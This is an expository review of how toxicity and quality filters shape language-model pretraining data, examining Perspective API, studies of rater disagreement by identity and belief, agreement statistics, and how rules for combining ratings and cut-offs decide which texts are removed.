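# Whose Judgments Language Models Inherit from Training-Data Filters

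## How language-model training data is filtered

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). It acquires most of this ability in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, in which it adjusts its internal numbers to predict each token from the ones before it, across a corpus of up to trillions of tokens. Much of the corpus comes from the public web. Developers delete a great deal of that text before training begins, some of it because another program has scored it as toxic or poor in quality. These scores are usually based on the judgments of people, either raters who judged sample texts or whoever picked the writing that counts as good. Raters often disagree, and most filters keep no record of their disagreement.

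Researchers use two related numbers, loss and perplexity, to measure how well a model predicts text, and lower is better for both. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Perplexity is the exponential of loss, so a loss of 4.6 is a perplexity of about 100, the uncertainty of picking blindly among 100 equally likely tokens. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) put random guessing at a loss of about 10.8, a perplexity near 50,000. A one-billion-parameter model that they trained on a small sample of raw web text reached a loss of 3.37, a perplexity of 29.

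### What developers remove, and how

Developers usually start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that contains essays and recipes as well as spam, page menus and abuse. They typically filter it for quality, then remove duplicates, then filter for toxicity, according to *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023). They filter for quality to make training more efficient, and for toxicity to keep the finished model from producing abuse.

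DCLM-Baseline, a standard filtered corpus, keeps only about 1% of Common Crawl. When Mohri and colleagues applied its filtering steps to their own sample, the filter for English text alone left 28.2% of the tokens, and the full set of simple rules (on language, repetition and the like) left 13%. Removing duplicates and low-scoring documents reduced that to 2.1%. So most deletion has nothing to do with judgments about what is offensive.

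Researchers now dispute whether quality filtering is needed at all. In the same experiments, models of 330 million parameters or more did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of five filtered versions, provided they trained for long enough. For a full pool of 240 trillion tokens, training on unfiltered data is projected to match training on filtered data only at around 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations. The experiments mainly measured loss on three reference corpora, which leaves open how much abuse the models would produce.

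*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports and sorts the filtering methods into eight groups. The methods in three of the groups work from the document's text.

- **Word lists** remove any text that contains a listed word, whatever the rest of the sentence means. Google's C4 corpus used a list of this kind, made up largely of sexual vocabulary.
- **Toxicity classifiers** give each text a score, based on patterns in examples that people have rated, and remove the texts that score too high. The developers of the multilingual model in *Apertus* (2025) dropped the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each of nine languages. A rule like that removes the same share from every language, however much or little abuse its web pages contain.
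- **Quality classifiers** score how far a document resembles writing that the developers consider good, and remove the texts that score too low. For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended as the model of good writing. Some newer projects, *Gaperon* (2025) among them, have a language model rate the examples instead.

### From a rating to a trained model

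A toxicity filter starts with human ratings. Several people read a comment, such as "You are an idiot", and say whether it is toxic. An aggregation rule then combines their answers into one label. For Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, three to ten paid raters looked at each comment. According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), a comment that six out of ten raters call toxic gets a label of 0.6. A scorer trained on many labelled comments can then score text that no rater has seen. The developer picks a cut-off and trains a new language model on the text that scores below it.

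Perspective's documentation uses "You are an idiot" as an example. According to *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* (2024), the comment may score 0.8, which the documentation interprets as eight in ten people finding it toxic. A filter would remove the comment with a cut-off of 0.7 but keep it with a cut-off of 0.9. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026), Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues reject the documentation's interpretation. They write that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of comments of which half were toxic, so a score does not correspond to any real share of readers.

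No one in this chain judges the individual documents that the filter removes. The raters judged other texts, mostly short comments, and the developer chose a cutoff score. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit that its documentation doesn't mention. A developer who submitted a whole web page would have received a score for only its opening lines.

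### Measuring agreement between raters

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of texts on which two raters give the same answer. It flatters them when one answer is rare. Two people who call nearly everything harmless will agree on most texts, even if they never pick out the same toxic ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of agreement, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance, given each rater's overall rate of "toxic" answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and its values of 1 and 0 have the same meanings. It can be used with any number of raters, graded scales and missing ratings, so it suits crowdsourced data, where each person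 sees only some of the texts.

Suppose two raters each judge 100 comments and differ on ten of them, with each rater calling five of those ten toxic.

| | Both say toxic | Only one says toxic | Both say not toxic | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 45 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Low agreement | 1 | 10 | 89 | 90% | 0.11 | 0.12 |

In the second row each rater found six toxic comments, and they had only one in common.

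Raw agreement and kappa can also diverge in real data. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 web sentences. The students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement. The sample was harder than ordinary web text because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed. An agreement coefficient also can't show why raters differ, because careless clicking and a consistent split between two groups of people can produce the same number.

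### Why removals go unnoticed

Training-data filtering is harder for the people it affects to notice than other kinds of filtering. When a moderator deletes a post, its author can find out and, on many sites, appeal. A chatbot's refusal appears on the user's screen, and a guardrail, a separate model that checks questions and answers while a chatbot is in use, interrupts the conversation. When a filter removes a web page from training data, the page stays online, its author isn't told, and the people who later use the model can't tell which texts were left out. Filtering also "happens before any model exists", as Hartmann and colleagues put it, so there is no unfiltered version to compare the model with unless someone pays to train one.

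Stranisci and Hardmeier found that most developers release neither their filtering scripts nor the results. One exception is the Portuguese project behind *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026). It kept 372 million documents for training and published a separate subset of another 2.9 million that it had set aside as toxic, so anyone can read those documents and object to their exclusion.

A more indirect check is to measure the trained model's loss on sample texts, because the model may predict a kind of writing badly if a filter removed much of it. A recurring case is African American English (AAE, or AAL or AAVE in some papers), a variety that many African Americans use. It has its own grammar. "She be working" means that she works regularly, and would not normally mean that she is working now. A reader who does not know the rules may mistake such sentences for errors, or ordinary words for insults. Hartmann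 and colleagues list AAE among the kinds of language that Perspective flags too often, along with LGBTQIA+ content and slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed.

### Perspective API

Perspective was developed in response to online harassment. According to *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021), its developers at Jigsaw had met women targeted by Gamergate, an online abuse campaign, and became convinced that abuse makes people give up on conversations. The service opened in 2017. Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, describes a trial at the New York Times, where moderators read about 11,000 comments a day and the paper could open only about a tenth of its articles to comments. Perspective was meant to help moderators sort comments by scoring them, and publishers decided how to use the scores.

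Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive someone out of the conversation. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this public definition requires both rudeness and a likely departure, whereas the instructions to raters require only one or the other. Neither version specifies whose departure counts.

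The first model learned from 100,000 comments with ten ratings each. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) repeats a report that it was as accurate as three raters combined. The raters saw each comment without the conversation around it. Rieder and Skop add that a score expresses how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic and does not measure how severe the comment is.

Perspective spread quickly, but reported usage varies. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports more than 1,000 partners and almost two billion uses a day, while Hartmann and colleagues, citing a 2021 Jigsaw source, give a peak of 500 million. Language-model developers were among the new users. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study the service. In 29 of them, researchers used it to filter training data, and in another 61 they used it to evaluate language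 models. Google and DeepMind have reported filtering pretraining text with Perspective. Because the count covers papers, it does not show how many commercial models were trained on data filtered with Perspective.

In a June 2023 interview, Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering and product at Jigsaw, discussed AI developers' new use of Perspective. Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* summarises her as saying that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it both to evaluate their models' output and to reduce harmful training data. Her printed answers are more cautious, naming the four companies when she discusses evaluation but describing filtering as something a developer "might" do. She also warned that "it's easy to overdo it", because people attack certain identities so often online that a toxicity filter can also remove ordinary discussion of those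 identities.

The move from comment sections to training data also removed the safeguard of human review. Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation because moderation models always make some mistakes. A filter that runs over billions of web pages is fully automated in practice, since no one could review them all. Jigsaw's documentation, in a copy on the site of the software tool ModsysML, recommends that researchers who filter data use high cut-offs such as 0.9 or 0.95, because low ones increase the potential for bias. High cut-offs limit the number of mistaken removals, but there is still no human reviewer to catch those that occur.

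Jigsaw also retrained the model without publishing a log of the changes, and users could not stay on an earlier version. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Two developers who used the same cut-off in different years may therefore have removed quite different texts.

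The service closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and it offers no help with moving to another system. After that date, nobody outside Google will be able to rerun an old filter. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets and have asked Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions to raters.

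Perspective's definition and ratings will outlast it. *["You" Is Not Toxic]* is one sign of this:

 the prompts in that 2026 paper ask language models to rate comments from 0 to 100 under Perspective's definition. The ratings live on in public datasets. Jigsaw has released about 160,000 Wikipedia comments that 5,000 crowd workers rated, and some two million more from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that shut down in 2017. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, learned from Jigsaw's data, and so did the toxicity classifier behind Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. Developers who switch to these tools will still be filtering by the judgments of Jigsaw's raters.

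## How raters disagree about toxicity, and why

The amount of disagreement depends heavily on which texts the raters see. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) recruited 17,280 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit or 4chan on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", and five people rated each of the 107,620 comments. All five gave the same rating to only 15% of comments. Even among comments whose middle rating was "not at all toxic", all five agreed on only 28%.

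In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) later computed a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.27 for these ratings, which means the raters disagreed 73% as much as they would have by chance.

Kumar and colleagues deliberately chose comments likely to divide people. In a pilot, raters agreed 90% of the time on comments that Perspective scored below 0.1, 80% on those above 0.9, and only 65 to 68% on those between 0.5 and 0.8. Half of the final collection came from that middle band. A random sample of web comments would contain many more that nobody finds toxic.

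Raters who agreed that a comment was toxic rarely agreed on why. They could tick any combination of insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexual harassment. Of the comments that all five raters called toxic, only 0.4% received the same ticks from each of them.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected many more ratings on far fewer texts. They had 123 raters in the United States each judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" counted as a judgment of "unsafe". After the researchers excluded 19 raters for poor work, just over 60% of the remaining judgments were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Xu and colleagues calculated an alpha of 0.24, though they included the 19 excluded raters.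 Conversations chosen to be provocative are very different from ordinary web pages, but the dataset shows that a hundred raters can disagree as much as five.

The DICES raters also differed from the company's own specialists. A trust-and-safety expert had labelled each conversation, and five more experts had checked the label. The expert label and the raters' majority label disagreed on 34% of conversations. In nearly all of those, the expert called the conversation unsafe and most raters called it safe.

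### Identity and experience

Kumar and colleagues also asked raters about themselves and estimated how each trait changed the odds of calling a random comment at least moderately toxic, with the other traits held constant. The odds are the probability that a rater calls the comment toxic divided by the probability that the rater does not. The odds for LGBTQ+ raters were 1.64 times those for other raters. If a rater who is not LGBTQ+ calls 30% of comments toxic, an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ rater would call about 41% toxic.

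Religion made the largest difference: raters who considered it very important had 1.84 times the odds of calling a comment toxic as those who considered it unimportant. People who had been targets of toxic content had 1.48 times the odds of those who had not, and parents had 1.33 times the odds of non-parents. Belonging to a racial or ethnic minority mattered less, with an odds ratio of 1.13. People who had seen others targeted were less likely to call a comment toxic (odds ratio 0.78), perhaps because they had become used to such content. The researchers asked about these experiences after the rating task, so the comments may have influenced the answers.

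The odds of flagging a comment did not differ significantly by gender or between conservatives and liberals. These odds show only how often people flag, so religious raters and LGBTQ+ raters, who both flagged more than others did, may have flagged different comments.

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared ratings of the same comments by three pools of raters in the United States: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and a control pool. The control pool included only people who were neither, so it was not a random cross-section of raters. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments from the Civil Comments collection. A third of the comments were sampled for mentions of African Americans and a third for mentions of LGBTQ people.

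On average, the rater pools barely differed in their toxicity judgments. Control raters had 0.96 times the odds of LGBTQ raters of calling a comment toxic, and their odds did not differ significantly from those of African American raters. The pools differed more on specific kinds of harm. African American raters had about 1.4 times the control pool's odds of seeing a threat, but slightly lower odds of seeing an insult.

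Although the average gap is small, on about 12% of comments a specialised pool's mean rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. These differences ran in both directions, so they largely cancelled out. Some of them must be due to chance, since an average of five ratings is unstable. But chance would not explain why 71% of the comments with large differences mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools' averages matched exactly.

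*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated each post, and the two sets of raters disagreed on the label for 27.5% of posts. Outsiders called posts toxic more often than members did, especially posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. The pattern reversed for posts about Asian people, where outsiders more often missed harm that members saw.

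Two features of the study limit the comparison with Goyal and colleagues. The posts came from an existing dataset of toxic text written by a language model. Raters also judged whether a post would be toxic to the target group, so raters outside the group were guessing at other people's reactions. Their extra "toxic" answers may reflect caution on the group's behalf more than their own offence.

### What raters believe

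Demographic categories stand in for experiences and beliefs that are harder to measure. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured some of these beliefs directly in *Annotators with Attitudes*, using questionnaires on racist beliefs, free speech, the harm of hate speech, traditional values and "language purism", the belief that there is one correct way to use English.

In the first study, 641 people in the United States rated 15 short posts. Five posts expressed anti-Black views in polite language, such as "Where is white history month?" Five were harmless posts in AAE, and five contained swearing not aimed at anyone. The table gives the correlations between raters' traits and their ratings. A correlation of 0 means there is no linear relation, and 1 or −1 means there is a perfect one. A dash marks a correlation that was not statistically significant.

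| Rater's trait | Anti-Black posts, rated offensive | AAE posts, rated racist | Vulgar posts, rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | – | – |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | – | 0.25 |
| Language purism | −0.15 | – | 0.11 |

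Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with the other. Racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variation in how offensive people found the anti-Black posts, a lot for a single questionnaire, but less than 1% of the variation in whether people found the AAE posts racist. No trait was significantly related to how *offensive* people found the AAE posts.

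Conservative raters found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did, and the swearing more offensive. In a mixed collection of comments, differences like these would partly cancel out, which may be why Kumar and colleagues found no overall difference between liberals and conservatives. A rater pool therefore cannot be called strict or lenient in general, because the same people may be strict about swearing and lenient about prejudice.

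The raters' race mattered less than their beliefs. Black raters found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white raters did, with averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. The two groups did not differ significantly on the AAE posts, which surprised the researchers.

A second study was closer to ordinary dataset building. Sap and colleagues had 173 people rate 571 real posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters for each post. Conservative raters now found the posts in African American English (AAE) more offensive and more racist. But some of those posts also contained swearing or slurs, so part of the effect may be a reaction to vulgarity rather than dialect.

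The researchers then compared these ratings with Perspective's scores for the same posts. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. This difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). On AAE posts, the scores followed language purists' ratings more closely than other raters' ratings, a statistically significant difference. The researchers call this comparison a pilot. It shows whose ratings the scores resemble, but doesn't establish who supplied the ratings that Perspective learned from.

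### Average gaps and individual raters

Such gaps between group averages do not show that a developer could predict a person's ratings from that person's race, age or politics. Treating a group's average as a description of each member is called the ecological fallacy.

Black raters gave the anti-Black posts higher ratings on average than white raters did, by 0.30 standard deviations (Cohen's d), but the two groups' ratings overlapped considerably. If ratings in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black rater would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white rater about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

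Even when two groups of raters differ widely, many individuals disagree with most of their own group. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation from the DICES data in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will wait. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called the exchange unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. Knowing a rater's race considerably improves a guess about their answer. Guessing "unsafe" for everyone would be right about 52% of the time, while guessing "unsafe" for every Black rater and "not unsafe" for every white rater would be right about 67% of the time, which still leaves a third of the guesses wrong.

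That conversation was chosen as an illustration because it divided people. Across 1,340 conversations and 252 raters in the United States and India, Homan and colleagues found that ratings did not clearly vary by race alone, but that combinations of traits mattered more. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to report a problem, while East Asian women were less likely. Grouping them together as "Asian women" would have averaged out this difference.

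Their statistical model also allows a rough comparison between the effects of demographics and those of individual raters. A version that included only the identities of the rater and the conversation accounted for about 59% of the variation in ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60%. The habits of individual raters and the content of the conversations already accounted for most of what the demographic traits could explain.

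Raters' traits were also mostly weakly associated with their labels in a study of political posts. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had 34 people label 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election as conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation or satire. They measured the associations with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1. The highest value was 0.27, between political ideology and the speculation label, and most of the others they report were between 0.06 and 0.17. For a yes-or-no label, the square of V is the share of variation associated with the group, so even the highest value corresponds to only about 7% of the variation.

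Raters further to the right used the hate speech label somewhat more often. This may not contradict Sap and colleagues' apparently opposite finding for anti-Black posts, because the label here also covered defamation and personal attacks on politicians. The pool included only three Republicans, so their personal habits could be mistaken for a party difference. The significance tests also counted about 3,000 judgments from 34 people, and one person's repeated judgments are not independent evidence about a group.

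Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested directly whether group membership helps to predict individuals. They took 111,780 of the ratings collected by Kumar and colleagues, from 5,002 raters, and trained three kinds of model to predict how each person would rate comments that the person had not yet seen:

- The baseline learned a separate pattern for each rater from that rater's other ratings.
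- A second model added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation, with one such attribute tested at a time.
- A third was built in the same way, but the researchers shuffled people among the groups at random.

The random version serves as a control, because extra components can improve a model even if they carry no information about people. The researchers scored the models on macro F1, which gives equal weight to the toxic and non-toxic answers and reaches 100 for perfect prediction. For women the scores were 62.2 with no groups, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random ones. For men they were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. The differences were not statistically significant for any of the four attributes.

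A follow-up, *Beyond Demographics* (2025), reached a similar result with large language models. Training the models on raters' gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve their predictions of individual ratings, but training them on each rater's earlier ratings helped by a relatively large margin.

These experiments show that demographics add little once a model has seen how a person rates, but demographics may still help when nothing else about the person is known. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that a group average can serve as a starting guess. They also tested attributes one at a time, on comments about all kinds of subjects, which easily dilutes effects tied to particular groups.

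Xu and colleagues, however, offer some evidence that demographic information helps predict raters' judgments. Their model sends each prediction through parts of the network that specialise by demographic group. On Kumar and colleagues' data, it outperformed every model they compared it with, for every group they examined. But one of those other models also used both individual and demographic information, and it did much worse. The design of the network evidently mattered, so demographic information alone cannot explain the improvement.

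The two kinds of result are compatible. Changing the mix of people in a rater pool can shift the average rating of certain texts, such as anti-Black posts, but one rater from each group would still not represent the group's views, because its members disagree with one another.

### Four sources of disagreement

Low agreement can have at least four causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

Some disagreement is simply error. People click the wrong button, stop reading or hurry through a dull task. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 raters, 15% of their pool, including people who had given every conversation the same answer or finished suspiciously fast. Before Wang and colleagues tightened the entry requirements, some workers marked everything true or everything false.

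Better screening removes some of this noise, but it can also remove honest dissent. Homan and colleagues treated disagreeing unusually often with other raters as one sign of unreliability, then checked flagged raters' answers by hand before excluding anyone. Without the manual check, an attentive rater with an unpopular view could look much like a careless one. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet fully separate sincere differences from noise.

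Raters also disagree because a text is ambiguous or its context is missing. Kumar and colleagues showed raters a reply about free college and slavery without the message it answered, and it produced some of the widest disagreement in the study. Without that message, a reader cannot tell whether the writer is mocking a racist argument or making one.

*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) examined how much disagreement comes from error and how much from interpretation. Three expert raters read Reddit comments along with the preceding conversation and described what each comment implied, and about whom. They then reviewed their differences on 47 English comments. At first, they had given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and counted differing answers as matches when both were right, they agreed on at least 72%. For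 example, in a comment about Turkey's earthquake and its president, one rater had recorded a claim about Turkish Muslims, while the others had recorded a claim about the president or his government. The comment contained both claims.

For most of the remaining differences, the raters accepted each other's readings as reasonable without sharing them. The sample was small and included only comments that all three already agreed had a toxic implication, so it leaves out disagreement over whether a text is toxic at all, which matters most for filtering.

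Adding context to a post can increase disagreement among raters as well as reduce it. Suvarna and colleagues had a language model write a preceding comment and a reply for many of their posts, in harmful and harmless versions. The added conversation changed many labels, making posts about Muslims, Black people and women more likely to be called toxic, and posts about the other groups less likely. Disagreement between group members and outsiders fell for posts about Asian and Black people but rose for posts about the other six groups. The added text can clarify a post, but it can also give raters more to interpret differently.

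A rater may also misread a harmless text because they are unfamiliar with its dialect. One AAE post in Sap and colleagues' study begins "ain't no problem in cutting ppl off" and then gives ordinary advice about friendship.

In an earlier experiment, published in 2019, Sap and other colleagues tested whether information about dialect could change raters' judgments. They told some raters a tweet's likely dialect, or prompted them to think about its author's likely race, before they judged it. Other raters saw only the tweet. Raters told that a tweet was likely in AAE were less likely to call it offensive. The words were the same in each condition, so the original judgments depended at least partly on what raters knew or assumed about the writer.

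Raters may have given fewer "offensive" answers because the information helped them understand the tweet, or because it made them reluctant to criticise a Black author. Only the first would make their ratings more accurate, and the lower rate alone is not enough to tell which happened. Goyal and colleagues also thought that asking people to imagine another group's experience has limits, which is one reason they recruited members of the groups themselves.

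Recruiting by race is an imperfect way to find people who know a dialect, because not every African American speaks AAE and many other people see it on social media. Sap and colleagues mention this wider use and differences of opinion within the Black community as possible reasons why Black and white raters judged the AAE posts alike.

Finally, people can understand a text in the same way but judge it by different standards. "I don't like black doctors", another of the anti-Black posts, is clear without a glossary or conversation history. The correlations with racist beliefs and support for free speech suggest that people disagreed about how objectionable such a statement is, and further explanation probably wouldn't settle that disagreement.

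Raters also disagree about whether toxic comments should be removed. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, 30% of participants would have allowed every comment they saw to remain on an online platform. A tenth of those participants had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic". Filters remove text because it is rated toxic, which these raters did not consider a reason for removal.

No study described here measures how much of the disagreement in a single dataset comes from each of the four causes. Such a study would have to ask the same people to rate the same texts again, first unchanged to catch slips, then with added context, and then with an explanation of the dialect. The disagreement that remained would be the best estimate of how much people's standards differ.

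### Two kinds of instruction

Whether a difference in standards is a problem depends on what the raters were asked to do. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish between prescriptive instructions, which ask every rater to apply one standard, and descriptive instructions, which invite raters to use their own judgment. A dataset labeled under descriptive instructions is a survey of the raters' opinions.

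The same disagreement means different things under each approach. If a rulebook says that all slurs are toxic, a rater who marks one as non-toxic has made a mistake, or the rulebook is unclear. If the question is "Do you find this toxic?", two opposite answers can both be correct. Röttger and colleagues advise dataset builders to choose one approach based on how they will use the data, and to document the choice. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives content moderation as an example of a use that suits prescriptive instructions, since a moderation system has to enforce one policy.

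Sap and colleagues used descriptive instructions in their 2021 study because they wanted to measure raters' own perceptions. A detailed rulebook would probably reduce some of the variation they found, but not necessarily eliminate it. Wang and colleagues gave their raters written definitions of each label, and alpha for hate speech was still only 0.18. Sap and colleagues also point out that earlier researchers found bias against AAE in datasets whose raters had followed detailed definitions. A rulebook makes raters more consistent only if they interpret it the same way, and if the people who wrote it misjudged a dialect, raters who follow it consistently will repeat the mistake.

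Many toxicity datasets mix the two approaches. Goyal and colleagues gave raters a definition of toxicity and accepted only people who matched the set answers on at least 75% of 50 screening questions. They left ambiguous examples about the two identity groups out of the screening so that it would not dictate the answers under study. Even so, selecting people who already shared a general idea of toxicity may have narrowed the differences between the rater pools.

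Perspective's definition is mixed in the same way. A rulebook could define what counts as rude, but each rater has to decide whose departure from the discussion matters. One rater may picture a friend leaving, while another pictures a stranger or a member of the group under discussion, and the recorded answer doesn't show which.

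## How separate ratings become one label and a cut-off

A scorer usually learns from texts that each carry a single value, so dataset builders have to combine the raters' answers first. An invented example shows how much can depend on the way they do it. Suppose that group A makes up 80% of a rater pool and group B the other 20%, and that the pool judges two texts:

- One is a harmless remark in group B's dialect. Half of A and 10% of B call it toxic, which comes to 42% of the pool (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%).
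- The other is a veiled insult to group B. Only 20% of A but 90% of B call it toxic, which comes to 34% of the pool (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 90%).

A developer who removes every text that at least 40% of the pool calls toxic will delete the dialect remark and keep the insult. If the developer gave the two groups equal weight, the same ratings would produce shares of 30% for the remark and 55% for the insult, so the same cut-off would delete the insult and keep the remark.

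Gaps this wide are unusual, since the rater pools that Goyal and colleagues compared rated most comments similarly. The example shows what can happen to particular texts, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

### Rules for combining ratings

Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, reviewed 135 hate-speech datasets in 36 languages. Most of the datasets reduce several ratings of a text to one label. The survey counts four ways of dealing with disagreement:

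| Method | Datasets | Share of the 135 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority vote | 48 | 36% |
| Extra raters from outside the original pool | 27 | 20% |
| Discarding disputed texts | 9 | 7% |
| Meetings to settle disagreements | 8 | 6% |

The survey mentions a few other rules without counting them, and it mainly covers public datasets, so companies may work differently.

A majority vote gives a text the label that most of its raters chose. A comment that two of three raters call toxic gets the same label as one that all three call toxic, so the label doesn't show whether anyone disagreed. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes sense only if a right answer exists and most raters tend to find it. Those assumptions suit datasets whose raters follow a prescriptive rulebook much better than datasets whose raters give their own opinions. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Consensus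 Trap*, a review of 346 papers on data labelling. They call majority voting a site of demographic discrimination, because the largest group in the rater pool can outvote the others on text after text.

Small panels add an element of luck. Datasets rarely put every text to a large pool, and three raters per text is a common number. If each rater calls a text toxic with probability p, the chance that at least two of three do so is

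3p²(1 − p) + p³

In a dataset with many such texts, three-person panels would label about 38% of the dialect remarks (p = 0.42) and 27% of the insults (p = 0.34) toxic, though a vote of the whole pool would label none of them toxic. About half of these panels (0.8³, or 51%) would include nobody from group B. A panel drawn entirely from A would label the insult toxic about 10% of the time, and one drawn entirely from B about 97% of the time.

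Some dataset builders require fewer or more votes than a majority. A few of the surveyed datasets label a text hateful once the number of "hateful" answers passes a set threshold, and at least one labels ties hateful. With two raters, that tie-break means either one alone can get a text labelled hateful. The table shows how the two invented texts fare under several rules, first with the original pool and then with a pool in which both groups are the same size.

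| | Dialect remark, 80:20 pool | Insult, 80:20 pool | Dialect remark, 50:50 pool | Insult, 50:50 pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of raters who call it toxic | 42% | 34% | 30% | 55% |
| Chance that at least one of three does | 80% | 71% | 66% | 91% |
| Chance that most of three do | 38% | 27% | 22% | 57% |
| Chance that all three do | 7% | 4% | 3% | 17% |

In the 80:20 pool, the dialect remark is more likely than the insult to count as toxic under every rule, because the result of each rule rises with the share of raters who say "toxic". No cut-off on that share removes only the insult. A cut-off at or below 34% removes both texts, one above 42% removes neither, and one in between removes only the dialect remark. To remove the insult and keep the remark, the developer has to change who rates the texts or how much each answer counts.

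A fairly small change in the mix of raters is enough to change which texts are removed. With the cut-off at 40%, the dialect remark is kept once group B makes up more than a quarter of the pool, and the insult is removed once B reaches about 29%. A dataset builder who recruits whoever is available may end up above or below those figures without knowing it. In the survey, 78 of 135 datasets include no information about who their raters were.

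#### Recording the share of raters

A soft label records the share of raters who chose each answer, so it distinguishes a two-to-one split from a unanimous vote. Perspective uses soft labels, and Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, also trained a separate toxicity classifier on soft labels at DeepMind. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI that detects toxic comments*, Jigsaw later published the individual answers of almost 9,000 raters, so others can recompute the labels under a different rule.

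With three raters, a soft label can take only four values (0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1), so it is a rough estimate of how a larger pool would answer. Soft labels also leave out who gave which answer, so 0.34 looks like mild, scattered disapproval even though nearly everyone in group B objected to the insult.

#### Weighting raters by estimated reliability

Some builders give more weight to raters who seem more reliable. The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed the standard method in 1979 for combining several doctors' assessments of the same patients. It assumes that each text has one true label, which nobody observes, and that each rater has their own error rate. It starts with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It then estimates how often each rater departs from those guesses, recalculates the labels with more weight on the raters who depart less often, and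 repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

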